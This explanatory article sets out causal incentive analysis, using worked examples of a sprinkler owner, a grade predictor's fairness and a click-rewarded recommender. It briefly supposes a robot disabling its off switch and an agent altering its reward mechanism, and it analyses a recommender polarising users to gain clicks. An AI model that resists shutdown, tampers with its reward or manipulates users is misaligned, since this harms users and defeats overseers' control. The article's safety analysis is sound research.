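# Causal incentive analysis: predicting what an agent would do with new actions or observations

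## Influence diagrams and what it means to add an option

Causal incentive analysis is a method for working out, from a diagram of causes and effects, what an agent stands to gain by knowing something, influencing something or acting in a new way. Researchers in AI safety developed it for machine learning systems that pursue an objective, and its most practical use concerns abilities that a system does not have yet. A company may want to know whether its recommendation algorithm would manipulate users' opinions if it had the means, or whether a robot would disable its off switch if it could reach the switch. Testing this by giving the system the ability can cause the harm that the company wants to avoid, so it would help to predict the system's behavior beforehand.

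Under certain assumptions, we can predict what an agent would do with a new ability, and much of the work is routine. We write down what the agent sees, what it can do, what its choices affect and what its goal is. Then we add the new ability and look for the course of action that best achieves the goal. The method is easiest to follow in an example that doesn't involve a machine.

### Mr Jones and his sprinkler

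Everitt, Fox and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, use the example of Mr Jones, who decides whether to water his lawn. Before deciding, he reads the weather forecast and knows whether his newspaper has arrived.

A causal influence diagram of Mr Jones's situation is a graph with three kinds of node. Chance nodes stand for things he does not control, here the weather, the forecast and the newspaper. A decision node, usually a rectangle, stands for his choice to run the sprinkler or leave it off. Utility nodes, usually diamonds, hold the numbers he wants to be large. One is for the greenness of the grass and the other is for the water bill, which gives him a reason to leave the sprinkler off. Most arrows mark direct causal effects: weather to forecast, weather to grass, sprinkler to grass, sprinkler to bill. Arrows into the decision node are information links, which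 show what he knows when he chooses. They run from the forecast and the newspaper but not from the weather, because he decides before he has seen the sky. The arrows may never form a loop.

So far there are no numbers. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, give the name structural causal influence model to a diagram that comes with them. Such a model has four parts:

- the diagram;
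- for each variable in it, a background variable that stands for whatever the diagram leaves out;
- for each variable except the decision, a function that fixes its value from its direct causes and its background variable;
- a probability distribution over the background variables, which are independent of one another.

All the randomness comes from the background variables. The model specifies a function for every other variable except the decision, whose function the agent chooses. This function, the agent's policy, maps what the agent observes, plus a random input that allows random choices, to an action. Once the policy is fixed, the model is an ordinary causal model, and we can compute the probability of any outcome. An optimal policy maximizes the expected sum of the utilities.

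*Causality: A Brief Introduction*, by Hammond, Everitt and colleagues, works through a version of the example in which rain falls with a probability of 30% and the grass turns green if it rains or the sprinkler runs. Suppose also that a green lawn is worth 10 to Mr Jones, that watering costs him 2, and that the forecast is right on 95% of days whatever the weather. Watering every day then earns him 8 on average, and never watering earns him 3. Watering only when the forecast is dry earns 8.29, the most of any policy. If the forecast is right on only 90% of days, following it earns 7.98, slightly less than watering every day, so the optimal policy is to ignore the forecast.

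Mr Jones has a use for a 95% forecast but not for a 90% forecast, although the diagram is the same in both cases. This is why researchers say that a diagram *admits* an incentive, meaning that at least one choice of numbers that fits the diagram produces it. The diagram therefore admits a use for the forecast in both cases.

### Open and closed paths

No choice of numbers would make the newspaper useful, and a test called d-separation can show this from the diagram alone. It determines whether information can pass along a path between two variables, which depends on the variables in between and on what someone already knows. Information, unlike causal influence, can travel against the arrows. For example, wet ground is evidence of rain.

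Suppose that A causes B and B causes C, or that B causes both A and C. A then carries information about C along this path only while B is unknown. If A and C instead both cause B, a pattern called a collider, A carries information about C along the path only once B, or something B causes, is known. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) uses the standard example of an alarm that either a burglar or a small earthquake can set off. Burglaries and earthquakes are unrelated, but if the alarm has gone off, news of an earthquake makes a burglary less likely.

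The forecast is connected to the grass through the weather, which affects both. Mr Jones has not seen the weather, so this path is open and the forecast can help him. Two paths connect the newspaper to the grass. The first goes through the sprinkler and is closed because he knows what he is deciding. The second goes from the newspaper to the sprinkler, back through the forecast to the weather, and then to the grass. The sprinkler is a collider on this path, so knowing the decision opens the path at that point. (A neighbour who knew that the sprinkler was on and that the paper had come might learn something about the forecast, if both influenced Mr Jones.) However, Mr Jones has read the forecast, which closes the path there. Researchers call a link like the newspaper's nonrequisite, meaning that he could do just as well without it.

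If every path between two variables is closed, the variables are independent whatever the diagram's parameters are. If at least one path is open, they are dependent for some parameter values and independent for others. The criterion for value of information applies this test to the paths between an observation and the utilities that the decision can affect.

### Interventions before and after the policy

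Intervening on a variable means replacing its function and leaving all the other functions unchanged. The arrows must represent causation for the model to predict the result correctly. Hammond and colleagues give figures for a sprinkler that runs on 30% of days, over grass that is always green when it runs and green 30% of the time when it does not. The grass is green on 51% of days, and the sprinkler is running on 59% of those green days. A model with an arrow from sprinkler to grass reproduces these frequencies, and so does a model with the arrow reversed, so observation alone cannot show which is right. But if someone paints the lawn green, the first model predicts that the sprinkler still runs on 30% of days, while the second predicts 59%.

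When the model contains an agent, the effect of an intervention also depends on whether the agent learns of it before choosing a policy. Suppose a prankster rigs the forecast so that it always predicts rain. If Mr Jones learns of this only after he has settled on following the forecast, he never waters, and his average falls from 8.29 to 3. If he learns of it before he chooses a policy, he ignores the forecast, waters every day and earns 8. The first case is called a post-policy intervention and the second a pre-policy intervention.

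MacDermott, Fox and colleagues distinguish pre-policy from post-policy interventions by giving every variable a companion node for its mechanism, meaning how the variable depends on its causes. A pre-policy intervention changes a mechanism, and a post-policy intervention changes the variable itself. For example, the sprinkler's mechanism is Mr Jones's watering policy. An arrow runs to this policy from the mechanism of the grass, because he would change his watering habits if the grass were a variety that needs less water. No arrow runs to it from the state of the grass on a given day.

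Most machine learning systems acquire their policy in training. A change that is present during training works like a pre-policy intervention, and a change made after the policy is frozen works like a post-policy one, unless the system can learn or plan a new policy while in use. This timing also matters for new abilities, because predicting what an agent would do with a new option assumes that the agent can take the option into account when choosing its policy.

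With several agents the distinction is even less clear, since one agent may know about a change that the others don't. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) covers these mixed cases. According to the paper, earlier work was limited to interventions visible either to all the agents or to none.

### Four ways to add an option

An agent's situation can grow in several ways, and the result in each case is an expanded option set.

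Adding an observation means adding an arrow into the decision. If Mr Jones's kitchen gets a window, he gains an information link from the weather. Nothing else in the model has to change, because the decision had no fixed function to begin with. We then compare the best he can do with the link to the best he can do without it. With the window, he waters on exactly the dry days and earns 8.6. The one restriction is that he cannot observe an effect of his decision before making it, such as how green the grass will turn out, because that arrow would create a cycle.

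Control over a variable means that the agent chooses the variable's function as well as its own policy. In Everitt and colleagues' 2021 definition, the new function may depend only on the variable's existing causes. If Mr Jones controlled the forecast, he could make it perfect and would again earn 8.6, but he could not make it depend on anything that has no arrow into it. If he controlled the weather, he would make it rain every day, leave the sprinkler off and earn 10. The literature calls the gain over 8.29 the value of control.

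A new effect is a new arrow out of the decision, and the variable at the end of that arrow needs a function that takes the decision into account. Hammond and colleagues describe birds that like to eat grass seed and whose only sign that Mr Jones has sown some is the sprinkler. In a simplified version, the birds come whenever he waters and eat seed worth 3. He was right to ignore the 90% forecast before, but now watering every day earns 5 and following the forecast earns 6, so he starts to follow it. The new effect has changed how he uses information he already had. If the birds learn from experience, they become a second agent, and the single-agent calculation is no longer enough.

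The fourth kind, a new action, can leave the diagram unchanged. MacDermott and colleagues treat a decision as a variable whose possible values are the agent's options, here "watering" and "not watering". A new action adds a value, and the functions for variables that depend on the decision must cover it. Suppose Mr Jones, with his 95% forecast, acquires a drip hose that costs 0.5 a day to run and keeps the lawn green on four dry days out of five. His best policy is to run the sprinkler when dry weather is forecast and the hose when rain is forecast, in case the forecast is wrong, for an average of 8.41. An analyst can work this out without watching him use the hose, but must know how often it keeps the lawn green on dry days.

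The formalism also allows the available options to depend on circumstances. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) adds explicit constraints on decisions to the structural causal influence model. In its example, a consumer cannot spend more in a period than the money at hand. Adding an option, such as a loan, would then loosen that constraint.

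What counts as new also depends on the diagram. MacDermott and colleagues observe that if the sprinkler breaks, Mr Jones has no agency left relative to the variables in their model, though he can still walk around his garden, which a larger model would include. In practice, a single change usually adds several things. For example, connecting a language model to a web browser gives it new observations, actions and effects.

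### From advice to prediction

Influence diagrams predate this use of them by more than forty years. They come from decision analysis, which helps people make hard choices under uncertainty. Howard and Matheson (2005), in *Influence Diagram Retrospective*, date the invention to the mid-1970s, while *Comment on Influence Diagram Retrospective* puts the first use in 1973. Analysts were then modelling political conflicts in the Persian Gulf to measure the value of the information that the US Defense Intelligence Agency was collecting. They would usually have used a decision tree, but a tree needs a branch for every way events might unfold, and there were too many scenarios. The analysts wanted smaller trees that needed fewer probability estimates, and found that the diagrams also made it easier for experts and policy makers to talk to each other. In *Influence Diagrams*, a reprint of their original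 paper, Howard and Matheson (2005) say the main attraction is that a computer can process the diagram and people without technical training can read it.

Researchers in automated reasoning paid less attention to influence diagrams. Pearl (2005), in *Influence Diagrams—Historical and Personal Perspectives*, attributes this to the diagrams' lack of formal foundations for tasks such as reading independencies off the graph. Bayesian networks, which became the field's focus, had such foundations from the start. The arrows in the older diagrams also did not have to be causal. The 2021 results on value of information still hold without that requirement, but most of the other incentives do require causal arrows, because they concern what happens when someone, or the agent itself, changes a variable.

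The 2019 paper, written at DeepMind, made every arrow causal and used the diagrams for a different purpose. In its running example, a system recommends how many calories a person should eat. The recommendation is the decision and the person's fitness is the utility. The system would need to know the person's physical activity but cannot observe it, so it relies on a step counter. A decision analyst would use such a diagram to advise the decision-maker, while Everitt and his co-authors use it to predict what the decision-maker will do. In 2021 they wrote that they "invert the perspective". A diagram with a single decision can also represent a task with many steps, since the decision can be the choice of an entire policy.

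Carey, Langlois and colleagues, writing from within the same group, objected in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (2020) that the 2019 definitions included things an agent cannot bring about. Under those definitions, a chess program would always have an incentive to make its opponent resign at once, and a pilot would have an incentive to observe the altitude even with sensors broken beyond repair. The criticism is fair when the aim is to explain an agent's present behaviour, and it led to narrower concepts that account for what the agent can actually do. The broader definitions are better suited to predicting what an agent would do with an ability it lacks, because they describe what it would pursue if it gained the means.

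### What the method takes for granted

Every figure calculated for Mr Jones depends on three assumptions, one of which is that the diagram is right. Everitt and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that the causal relationships must be known, but said designers already know many of them because they chose the system's inputs and objective. This knowledge helps less when options are added, because the functions must then cover situations the system has never been in.

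Even the choice of variables can go wrong. A reader of Hammond and colleagues' post imagined a sensor that turns the sprinkler on when there is a violet cube on the lawn. The owner puts out a cube that looks violet to him, but its paint is a fine mixture of red and blue, so the sensor does not detect it and the grass dies. The group replied that the owner and the sensor were measuring different variables, that careful testing usually catches such mismatches, and that any language for describing AI systems has the same problem. All of that is true, but testing is limited when an ability is too dangerous to try out.

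The method also assumes that the analyst knows the agent's goal. Suppose the analyst has watched Mr Jones for a year, and he watered his lawn whenever the forecast was dry. He may want a green lawn at a low cost, or he may simply like doing what the forecast suggests. Both goals fit everything he has done, but once he gets the kitchen window, he would start looking at the sky if he had the first goal and keep relying on the forecast if he had the second.

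The remaining assumption is that the agent acts optimally. Everitt, Fox and colleagues remark that comparing Mr Jones's expected utility with and without an observation only makes sense if he adapts appropriately to each situation. If he waters every day out of habit, his expected utility stays at 8 even with the window, although the model predicts 8.6.

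## A grade predictor given a new input

The main example in the 2021 paper by Everitt and colleagues is a university that uses a model to predict its applicants' grades. In their diagram, an applicant's race affects which high school they attend, the school affects the quality of their education, and education affects their university grade. Gender affects none of these. The predictor's inputs are each applicant's gender and high school. Its decision is the predicted grade, and its utility is accuracy, which depends on the predicted grade and the actual one. The university wants accurate predictions but does not want the model to treat applicants differently because of their race or gender.

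Now someone proposes to show the predictor each applicant's race as well. This would add a single information link to the diagram. We already know the rest of the diagram and the predictor's goal, so with some numbers we can work out exactly what an optimal predictor would do.

### What race is worth to the predictor

Suppose half the applicants belong to group 1 and half to group 2. School A takes 80% of group 1 and 20% of group 2, and school B takes everyone else. Of the applicants from school A, 80% later get a high grade, compared with 30% of those from school B. The predictor scores 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one.

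If the predictor sees neither race nor school, its best option is to predict a high grade for everyone, which is right 55% of the time. If it sees only race, it predicts a high grade for group 1 and a low grade for group 2, because 70% of group 1 and 40% of group 2 will get a high grade. It is then right 65% of the time. If it sees only the school, it predicts a high grade for school A and a low grade for school B, and is right 75% of the time. If it sees both, it is still right 75% of the time, because race adds no information about the grade once the school is known.

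An observation is *material* if the agent's best attainable expected utility would fall without it. For this predictor, the school is material and gender is not. Value of information extends this idea to variables the agent does not yet observe. It is the gain in best attainable expected utility from adding the information link. Race has a value of information of 0.10 when the predictor can't observe the school and zero when it can. The same calculation works for any variable the decision does not affect, including facts about how someone will score the agent.

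### Testing the diagram without numbers

To apply the graphical criterion for value of information, we draw the new link from race to the predicted grade and look for an open path from race to a utility that the decision can affect, treating the decision and all the agent's other observations as known. If there is no open path, the link is nonrequisite, and observing race has no value to the agent, whatever the percentages are.

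Race is connected to accuracy through school, education and the actual grade. This path is open only when the predictor can't see the school. Gender is in the same position as Mr Jones's newspaper, because its only connection to the grade is through the prediction.

To see why the criterion never misses a possible incentive, suppose that every path is closed. Then, for any given prediction and values of the other observations, the expected accuracy is the same whatever the applicant's race. The best prediction for someone from school A in group 1 is therefore also the best for someone from school A in group 2. So we can change any optimal policy that uses race to treat every applicant as a member of group 1, and it will do just as well. The predictor therefore loses no accuracy by ignoring race, whatever the percentages are.

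Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can drop all its nonrequisite observations at once, but this is not always true of requisite observations that happen to be immaterial. If the school's name appears on both the application form and the transcript, the predictor can do without either document but not without both. The graphical criterion keeps both links because the diagram does not show that the two documents always agree.

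The converse is harder to prove. An open path allows race and accuracy to be dependent, but dependence is not enough to make race valuable. Suppose 90% of applicants from school A and 60% from school B get a high grade, and the predictor can't see the school. If the two groups attend the schools in different proportions, so that 84% of group 1 and 66% of group 2 get a high grade, then race is informative. But the predictor should still predict a high grade for everyone, and it is right 75% of the time with or without race. In a 1999 attempt at a proof, Nielsen and Jensen inferred value directly from dependence. The 2021 paper gives what Everitt and his co-authors believe is the first correct proof.

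For any diagram with an open path, the proof shows how to build a model in which the observation has value. In the simplest case, race is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and school, education and grade all take the same value as race. The utility is the grade multiplied by the prediction, which is also +1 or −1. A predictor that sees race always scores 1, while one that does not averages 0.

Paths with a collider need a different construction. For example, an agent might have to name the second of two hidden coins when it already observes whether they match. Neither that observation nor seeing the first coin helps alone, since each leaves the second coin equally likely to be heads or tails, but together they determine the answer. Longer paths chain several such coins together. Because the construction always works, the criterion is *complete*, meaning that no other test that uses only the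 diagram could rule out more cases.

### Responding to race without seeing it

A predictor that observes the school gains no accuracy from also observing race, but it still treats the two groups differently, predicting a high grade for 80% of group 1 and 20% of group 2. The concept of a response incentive captures this. A policy responds to a variable if setting the variable to a different value would change the decision in at least one possible case. The variable has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it. This change to the variable is a post-policy intervention.

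For example, if an applicant from group 2 who went to school B had been of a different race, with every background variable the same, they might have gone to school A, and the predictor would then have predicted a high grade. How many applicants' predictions would change with their race depends on the functions in the model as well as on the percentages. Suppose each applicant draws a number from 1 to 100, and school A takes members of group 1 with numbers up to 80 and members of group 2 with numbers up to 20. A change of race would then change the school, and so the prediction, for 60% of applicants. If school A instead takes members of group 2 with numbers above 80, a change of race would change the prediction for every applicant. There is a response incentive on race in both cases.

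To test for a response incentive, we remove every nonrequisite information link from the diagram, which gives the reduced graph. The diagram admits a response incentive on a variable if and only if the reduced graph has a directed path from that variable to the decision. Race has such a path through the school, but gender does not because its link to the prediction is nonrequisite.

A variable can also have value of information but no response incentive, as altitude does for the pilot with broken sensors in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*.

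Response incentives are closely related to counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017. A policy is *counterfactually fair* with respect to an attribute such as race if, given what the decision-maker saw and the person's actual race, each decision would have been just as likely had the person's race been different. Everitt and colleagues prove that all optimal policies violate this condition exactly when the attribute has a response incentive.

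One direction of the proof needs care because a fair policy may choose at random, so an individual decision may change with the attribute even though the probabilities do not. The solution is to replace the random policy with one that always picks, among the decisions the original sometimes takes, the one that comes first in some fixed order. This new policy is also optimal, and it never responds to the attribute.

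A predictor can be unfair even without an incentive to be. If exactly half the applicants from school B got a high grade, a predictor could use gender to decide which of them to predict high grades for, without losing accuracy. The lack of a response incentive on gender guarantees only that some optimal predictor ignores gender, so the university would still have to check that the one it trained does.

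The incentive can also come from someone else's unfairness. *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (Carey, Lee and Evans, 2024) describes a recruiter who wants as many recruits as possible to be hired. If employers hire men and women at different rates, the recruiter does best by recruiting them at different rates too.

### Hiding the school

To remove the response incentive on race, the university could stop showing the predictor the school. No directed path then leads from race to the prediction, so the predictor cannot respond to race at all. Its accuracy falls from 0.75 to 0.55, however, and race now has value of information. The table gives the position for each set of inputs. (The predictor also sees gender, which makes no difference.)

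| What the predictor sees | Best accuracy | Value of information of race | Response incentive on race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.55 | 0.10 | No |
| School | 0.75 | 0 | Yes |
| Race | 0.65 | 0.10 | Yes |
| School and race | 0.75 | 0 | Yes |

The predictor that receives neither input is fair with respect to race only as long as it has no access to race. If it received race as an input, it would predict a high grade for everyone in group 1 and a low grade for everyone in group 2, even though 40% of group 2 would actually get a high grade.

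Everitt and colleagues point out that a system can also gain such access by accident, through an input that correlates with the sensitive attribute. Suppose the university adds applicants' postcodes, and that a postcode indicates the right group 90% of the time but is otherwise unrelated to school. The best possible accuracy rises from 0.55 to 0.62, and if race affects where people live, the system again has a response incentive on race. Checking value of information can reveal this risk before anyone adds the postcode. It does not identify which inputs will act as proxies for race, and a formal account of proxies is still missing.

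The two concepts also differ in how much they depend on the causal assumptions. Suppose race does not affect school, and the family's neighbourhood explains the link between them. If the percentages stay the same, knowing race is still worth 0.10 when the school is hidden. But changing an applicant's race would no longer change their school, so a predictor that sees the school has no response incentive on race. Whether this predictor is counterfactually fair therefore depends on a causal claim that admissions data alone may not settle.

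### What "admits" allows us to predict

If a correct diagram does not admit value of information for a variable, an optimal agent would not give up anything to observe that variable.

Even when a diagram allows a variable to have value, the variable may have none under the actual numbers, just as the 90% forecast had none for Mr Jones. With success rates of 90% and 60%, neither race nor school has any value to the predictor.

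The gain from a new input depends on the objective as well as the percentages. Suppose the predictor must state the probability of a high grade and its loss is the squared error. With the same success rates, seeing race would now reduce its average loss from 0.1875 to 0.1794. So even after a positive result from the diagram, we need the numbers to say whether the agent would use the new input and how much it would gain. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria cannot compare the strength of different incentives.

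Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *What You Earn from What You Learn*, propose a way to measure how much extra information could help an agent without knowing the agent's goal. They fix what the agent can observe and how likely each event is, then find the largest factor by which the extra information could multiply the agent's expected payoff, allowing payoffs to be any non-negative numbers. For example, if a used car is equally likely to be good or bad and the buyer cannot tell which, an inspection can at most double the buyer's expected payoff.

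By the same reasoning, showing the grade predictor an applicant's race can at most double its payoff. Without race, it can still choose the best action for whichever group contributes more to the payoff, which gives it at least half of what it could get with race. It reaches this limit if it is rewarded for guessing the applicant's group. When it is rewarded for accuracy and the school is hidden, showing it race multiplies its payoff by about 1.18.

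The limit is still 2 when the predictor sees the school, because the measure allows payoffs that depend directly on race, even though the grade predictor's diagram rules them out. The measure is therefore most useful when we do not know the agent's goal, since the diagram can give a more precise answer when we do.

### Several decisions

Everitt and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, describe two ways to apply the single-decision criteria to systems that make a series of decisions. We can treat the whole policy as one decision, but then we cannot tell at which step an observation is useful. Or we can analyse one decision and hold the others fixed, but an agent that gains an observation at one step may want to change what it does at other steps too.

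van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, analyse all the decisions together. Their result applies to *soluble* diagrams, in which we can order the decisions so that the best rule for each one does not depend on the rules the agent followed earlier. This is always possible if the agent remembers all its past observations and decisions, and sometimes possible if it forgets some of them. The criterion is to remove nonrequisite links one by one until none are left. An event outside the agent's control can have value for a decision if and only if the link between them survives.

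Removing one link can make another nonrequisite. Suppose the university's system writes a short note based on the applicant's school, then predicts the grade from the note and the school. At first, the link from the school to the note passes the test, because the school is relevant to the grade and the note feeds into the prediction. But a system that observes the school does not need the note, so we remove the link from the note to the prediction. The note then has no effect on the system's objective, so we can also remove the link from the school to the note.

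Nilsson and Lauritzen showed in 2000 that this procedure never misses a possible incentive. Van Merwijk and his co-authors needed a new construction to show that it is complete. Suppose an agent sees the same coin flip before each of two decisions and earns a point if the second decision matches it. Seeing the coin flip before the first decision is then worthless, because the agent can match it in the second decision without help from the first.

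The solution is to give the second decision an extra task. There are two hidden bits, numbered 0 and 1, and the first decision determines which one the agent sees. In the second decision, the agent names one of the bits and states its value. It earns one point if the value is right and another if the bit's number matches the coin, with heads counting as 1. The agent can be sure only of the bit it has seen, so to earn both points every time, it must choose to see the bit that matches the coin. If it sees the coin before the first decision, it can always earn 2 points. If not, it earns at most 1.75 on average. With more decisions, each one that passes information along gets a task of this kind, and the proof works backwards from the last decision.

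van Merwijk and colleagues apply the criterion to an AI system that receives a suggested action from a person at every step. Each suggestion can have value of information, because it may tell the system something about the reward. This agrees with an earlier claim that such a system can learn what its reward is from the orders it receives.

The theorem does not cover whether an agent benefits from remembering its own past decisions. An agent that makes its first decision without any observations can choose that action in advance, so it doesn't need to remember it. In other cases memory is essential. Carey and colleagues consider an agent that sees a coin before its first decision but sees only that decision before its second. It receives 1 if the second decision matches the coin. The agent can always receive 1 by copying the coin in its first decision and then copying that decision in its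 second. If it couldn't see its first decision, it would average 0.5. This diagram is not soluble, because the agent can interpret its first decision only if it knows which rule it followed in making it.

Carey and colleagues prove that in a wide class of such diagrams every observation can be material. They leave open whether the strongest known test, by Lee and Bareinboim, rules out everything that a diagram alone can rule out. The question is hard because an agent can make up for a missing observation by encoding the information in its other decisions. In one of their examples, two other decisions jointly encode the missing value and still serve their original purposes, so the agent loses nothing.

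### When other agents react

An extra observation can never make an optimal agent worse off when there are no other agents, because the agent can always ignore it. It can make the agent worse off when others know that the agent has the observation and change their behaviour. Berker and colleagues mention a similar result for memory, which can hurt a player in a two-player game but not in a single-player problem.

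A used car is for sale at a fixed price of 5 and is equally likely to be good or bad. A good car is worth 6 to the seller and 10 to the buyer, and a bad one is worth 0 to the seller and 2 to the buyer. If neither knows which it is, the car is worth 3 on average to the seller and 6 to the buyer, so they trade and the seller gains 2.

If the seller learns the car's quality without the buyer knowing, the seller keeps good cars and sells bad ones, for an average gain of 2.5. If the buyer knows the seller has this information, they will realise that only bad cars are for sale at this price and refuse to buy, so the seller's gain falls to 0. A single-agent analysis holds the buyer's behaviour fixed, so it values the information at 0.5, when it actually reduces the seller's gain by 2.

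The Working Group allows the single-decision criteria only if no other mechanism in the model, including other agents' policies, adapts to the change under study. For the grade predictor, applicants must therefore behave as before when the university starts collecting data on race. If they learn of the new input and decline to state their race, the predictor that lacks the school as an input returns to an accuracy of 0.55. If it also relied on details that applicants supply voluntarily, and some applicants stopped supplying them, it could become less accurate than before.

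## A recommender that can change its users' opinions

In the other main example of the 2021 paper by Everitt and colleagues, an algorithm chooses a series of posts for a user and earns a reward for clicks. The difficulty is that a recommendation can change the person who reads it, whereas a predicted grade does not change the grade an applicant goes on to get. The designers want the algorithm to show posts that suit the user's interests, and don't want it to show polarising posts to make the user's clicks easier to predict.

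The algorithm sees a model of the user's original opinions before it chooses posts to show. The posts and the original opinions together produce the user's influenced opinions. The algorithm's utility is clicks, which depend on both the posts and the influenced opinions. The posts can therefore get clicks either by matching the user's opinions or by changing them.

### What control would be worth

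Mr Jones would have gained from controlling the forecast, and more from controlling the weather. Formally, a variable X has positive value of control if

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \;<\; \max_{\pi,\,g^X}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U_{g^X}]$$

The left side is the expected utility of the best policy π. On the right, the agent also chooses X's function, g.

To test whether a diagram admits value of control for a variable X, we remove the nonrequisite information links and look for a directed path from X to a utility in the resulting reduced graph. Mr Jones's newspaper fails the test because its only directed path to the grass runs through a nonrequisite link. In the recommender's diagram, every variable except the decision passes.

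The test never misses a case where controlling X is useful. If there is no such path, letting the agent set X leaves the arrows unchanged, so the agent can still ignore its nonrequisite observations without losing utility. X then has no way to affect the utility, and the agent could do equally well by following the same policy without controlling X. Conversely, Everitt and colleagues show that whenever a path exists, some choice of numbers makes control useful, either because X raises the utility directly or because it gives the agent better information.

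The user's original opinions also pass this test, although the recommender cannot change what the user thought before seeing any posts.

### The influence it already has

The instrumental control incentive is limited to variables that the agent can affect. Its definition uses a nested counterfactual, one hypothetical inside another. Suppose the recommender shows a certain post. Then $O_d$ is the opinion O that the user would have had after a different post, d, and $U_{O_d}$ is the number of clicks that the post actually shown would have got from a user with that opinion. Post d affects $U_{O_d}$ only through the user's opinion.

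*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* gives a similar example of a lecturer deciding whether to put a lecture online. The nested counterfactual is how well students would do in the test if the lecture stayed offline but attendance were what it would have been with the lecture online.

There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy π*, some alternative decision d gives

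$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid \mathbf{pa}^D] \;\neq\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid \mathbf{pa}^D]$$

where $\mathbf{pa}^D$ stands for what the agent has observed. In their post for the Causal Incentives Working Group, Everitt and colleagues explain this by imagining that the agent has two copies of its decision. One copy influences the world only through X, and the other influences it in every other way. If the first copy makes a difference to the utility, there is an instrumental control incentive on X.

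A diagram admits the incentive if and only if it has a directed path from the decision to a utility that passes through X. If no path leads from the decision to X, a different decision would not change X. If no path leads from X to a utility, changing X would not change the utility. In both cases $U_{X_d}$ equals $U$, whatever numbers the model uses. In the recommender's diagram, only the influenced opinions and the clicks lie on such a path.

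### A calm post and a polarising one

Suppose the user starts out moderate and the recommender shows one post. A calm post gets a click with probability 0.5 from a moderate user and 0.4 from an extreme one. A polarising post first makes the user extreme with probability q, then gets a click with probability 0.3 if the user is still moderate and 0.9 if the user is now extreme.

If q is 0.6, the polarising post gets a click with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66, which is higher than the calm post's 0.5. In general, the probability is 0.3 + 0.6q, which is more than 0.5 only when q exceeds one third. The diagram is the same for every q above zero.

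| q | Clicks, calm post | Clicks, polarising post | Gain from full control of opinion | Clicks on the better post if opinion had responded to the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.30 |

The last column is the nested counterfactual. At q = 0.6 the better post is the polarising one, and it would get only 0.3 clicks from a user whose opinion had responded to a calm post, so the effect on opinion is worth 0.36 clicks. At q = 0.2 the better post is the calm one, which would get 0.48 clicks instead of 0.5 if the user's opinion had responded to the polarising post. The recommender has an instrumental control incentive here too, but it is tiny and favours keeping the user moderate. The definition covers both cases because it only requires the two sides to differ. The graph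 therefore doesn't show whether a recommender radicalises its users or gains by leaving them alone.

Everitt and colleagues mention a related test by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, in which we check whether the agent would have acted differently if its decision had no influence on the variable. At q = 0.6 it would have, since the calm post is better for a user who stays moderate. At q = 0.2 it would have shown the calm post anyway. This test separates the two cases, but only once we have the numbers, because its graphical condition is the same.

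At q = 0 the recommender has no influence on opinions and no instrumental control incentive, but control of opinions would still be worth 0.4. At q = 1 additional control is worth nothing, because the recommender already has all the control it needs. To predict whether it would polarise people, we need an estimate of q, and the obvious way to get one is to show polarising posts to real users.

### Rewarding predicted clicks

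Designers would not need to know q if they changed the reward. Everitt and colleagues suggest training a separate model to predict whether the user would click on each post, and rewarding the recommender for predicted clicks instead of real ones. The influenced opinions then no longer affect the utility, so the recommender has no instrumental control incentive on them. It still has one on predicted clicks, so it has a reason to choose posts the user likes. In the example, the calm post would score 0.5 and the polarising post 0.3, whatever q is.

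This works only if the model predicts what users would click on with their original opinions. If the designers train it on ordinary logs from users who have already read many posts, its predictions will reflect the changes of opinion those posts caused. Everitt and colleagues suggest training it to predict how many clicks each post would get if the user saw it on its own.

That removes the effect of earlier posts, but it would not be enough in the example above, where the post changes the user's opinion before the click. The polarising post gets 0.66 even on its own. The designers would also have to measure opinions to find that users who read the post and stay moderate click on it only 30% of the time.

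### Path-specific objectives

The same idea applies to more than opinions. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) calls part of an agent's environment *delicate* if a reward for it is hard to specify and deliberately influencing it can easily do harm. People's political beliefs are an example, because it may be wrong for a designer to rank them at all. Other examples are the market price of an asset, which may be illegal to influence deliberately, and the mechanism that computes the agent's own reward, which the agent might alter.

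Under a path-specific objective, the agent maximises only the part of its effect on the reward that does not pass through the delicate variables, Z. To score an action a, the designers choose a default action, ā, and compute $U_{\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a},\,a}$, the utility that would result if the agent took action a while the delicate variables behaved as they would have under ā. Later actions follow a policy that the designers fix in advance for this calculation.

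If the default in our example is the calm post, the polarising post scores 0.3 and the calm post 0.5, so the recommender shows the calm one. A different default can reverse this result. If the default is the polarising post and q is 0.6, the scores are calculated as if 60% of users become extreme whatever the recommender does. The calm post then scores 0.44 and the polarising post 0.66. The recommender therefore shows the polarising post, and 60% of its users do become extreme, even though it has no incentive to influence their opinions.

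Farquhar and colleagues describe three ways to estimate how the delicate variables would have behaved:

- Simulate a policy that the designers trust and see what happens to the variables. This is the most principled method, but it needs a good simulation of the whole system.
- Use a rule for how the variables usually change. The designers must know how opinions tend to develop.
- Hold the variables at their initial values. The designers must be able to record those values and must expect little change. Rewarding predicted clicks is a method of this kind.

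Whichever they use, the estimate must not depend on the agent's current action, even indirectly, or the incentive returns.

Beyond a single time step, experiments alone cannot reveal the path-specific effect. Suppose a post makes the user more likely to come back tomorrow. The objective should count the extra clicks this brings, but ignore how the extra posts the user sees may change their opinions. To compute the score, we would need to count the clicks of a user who comes back, while their opinions form as if they had behaved as they would under the default. We can't run that experiment on a real person, but a simulation can compute both cases and combine them.

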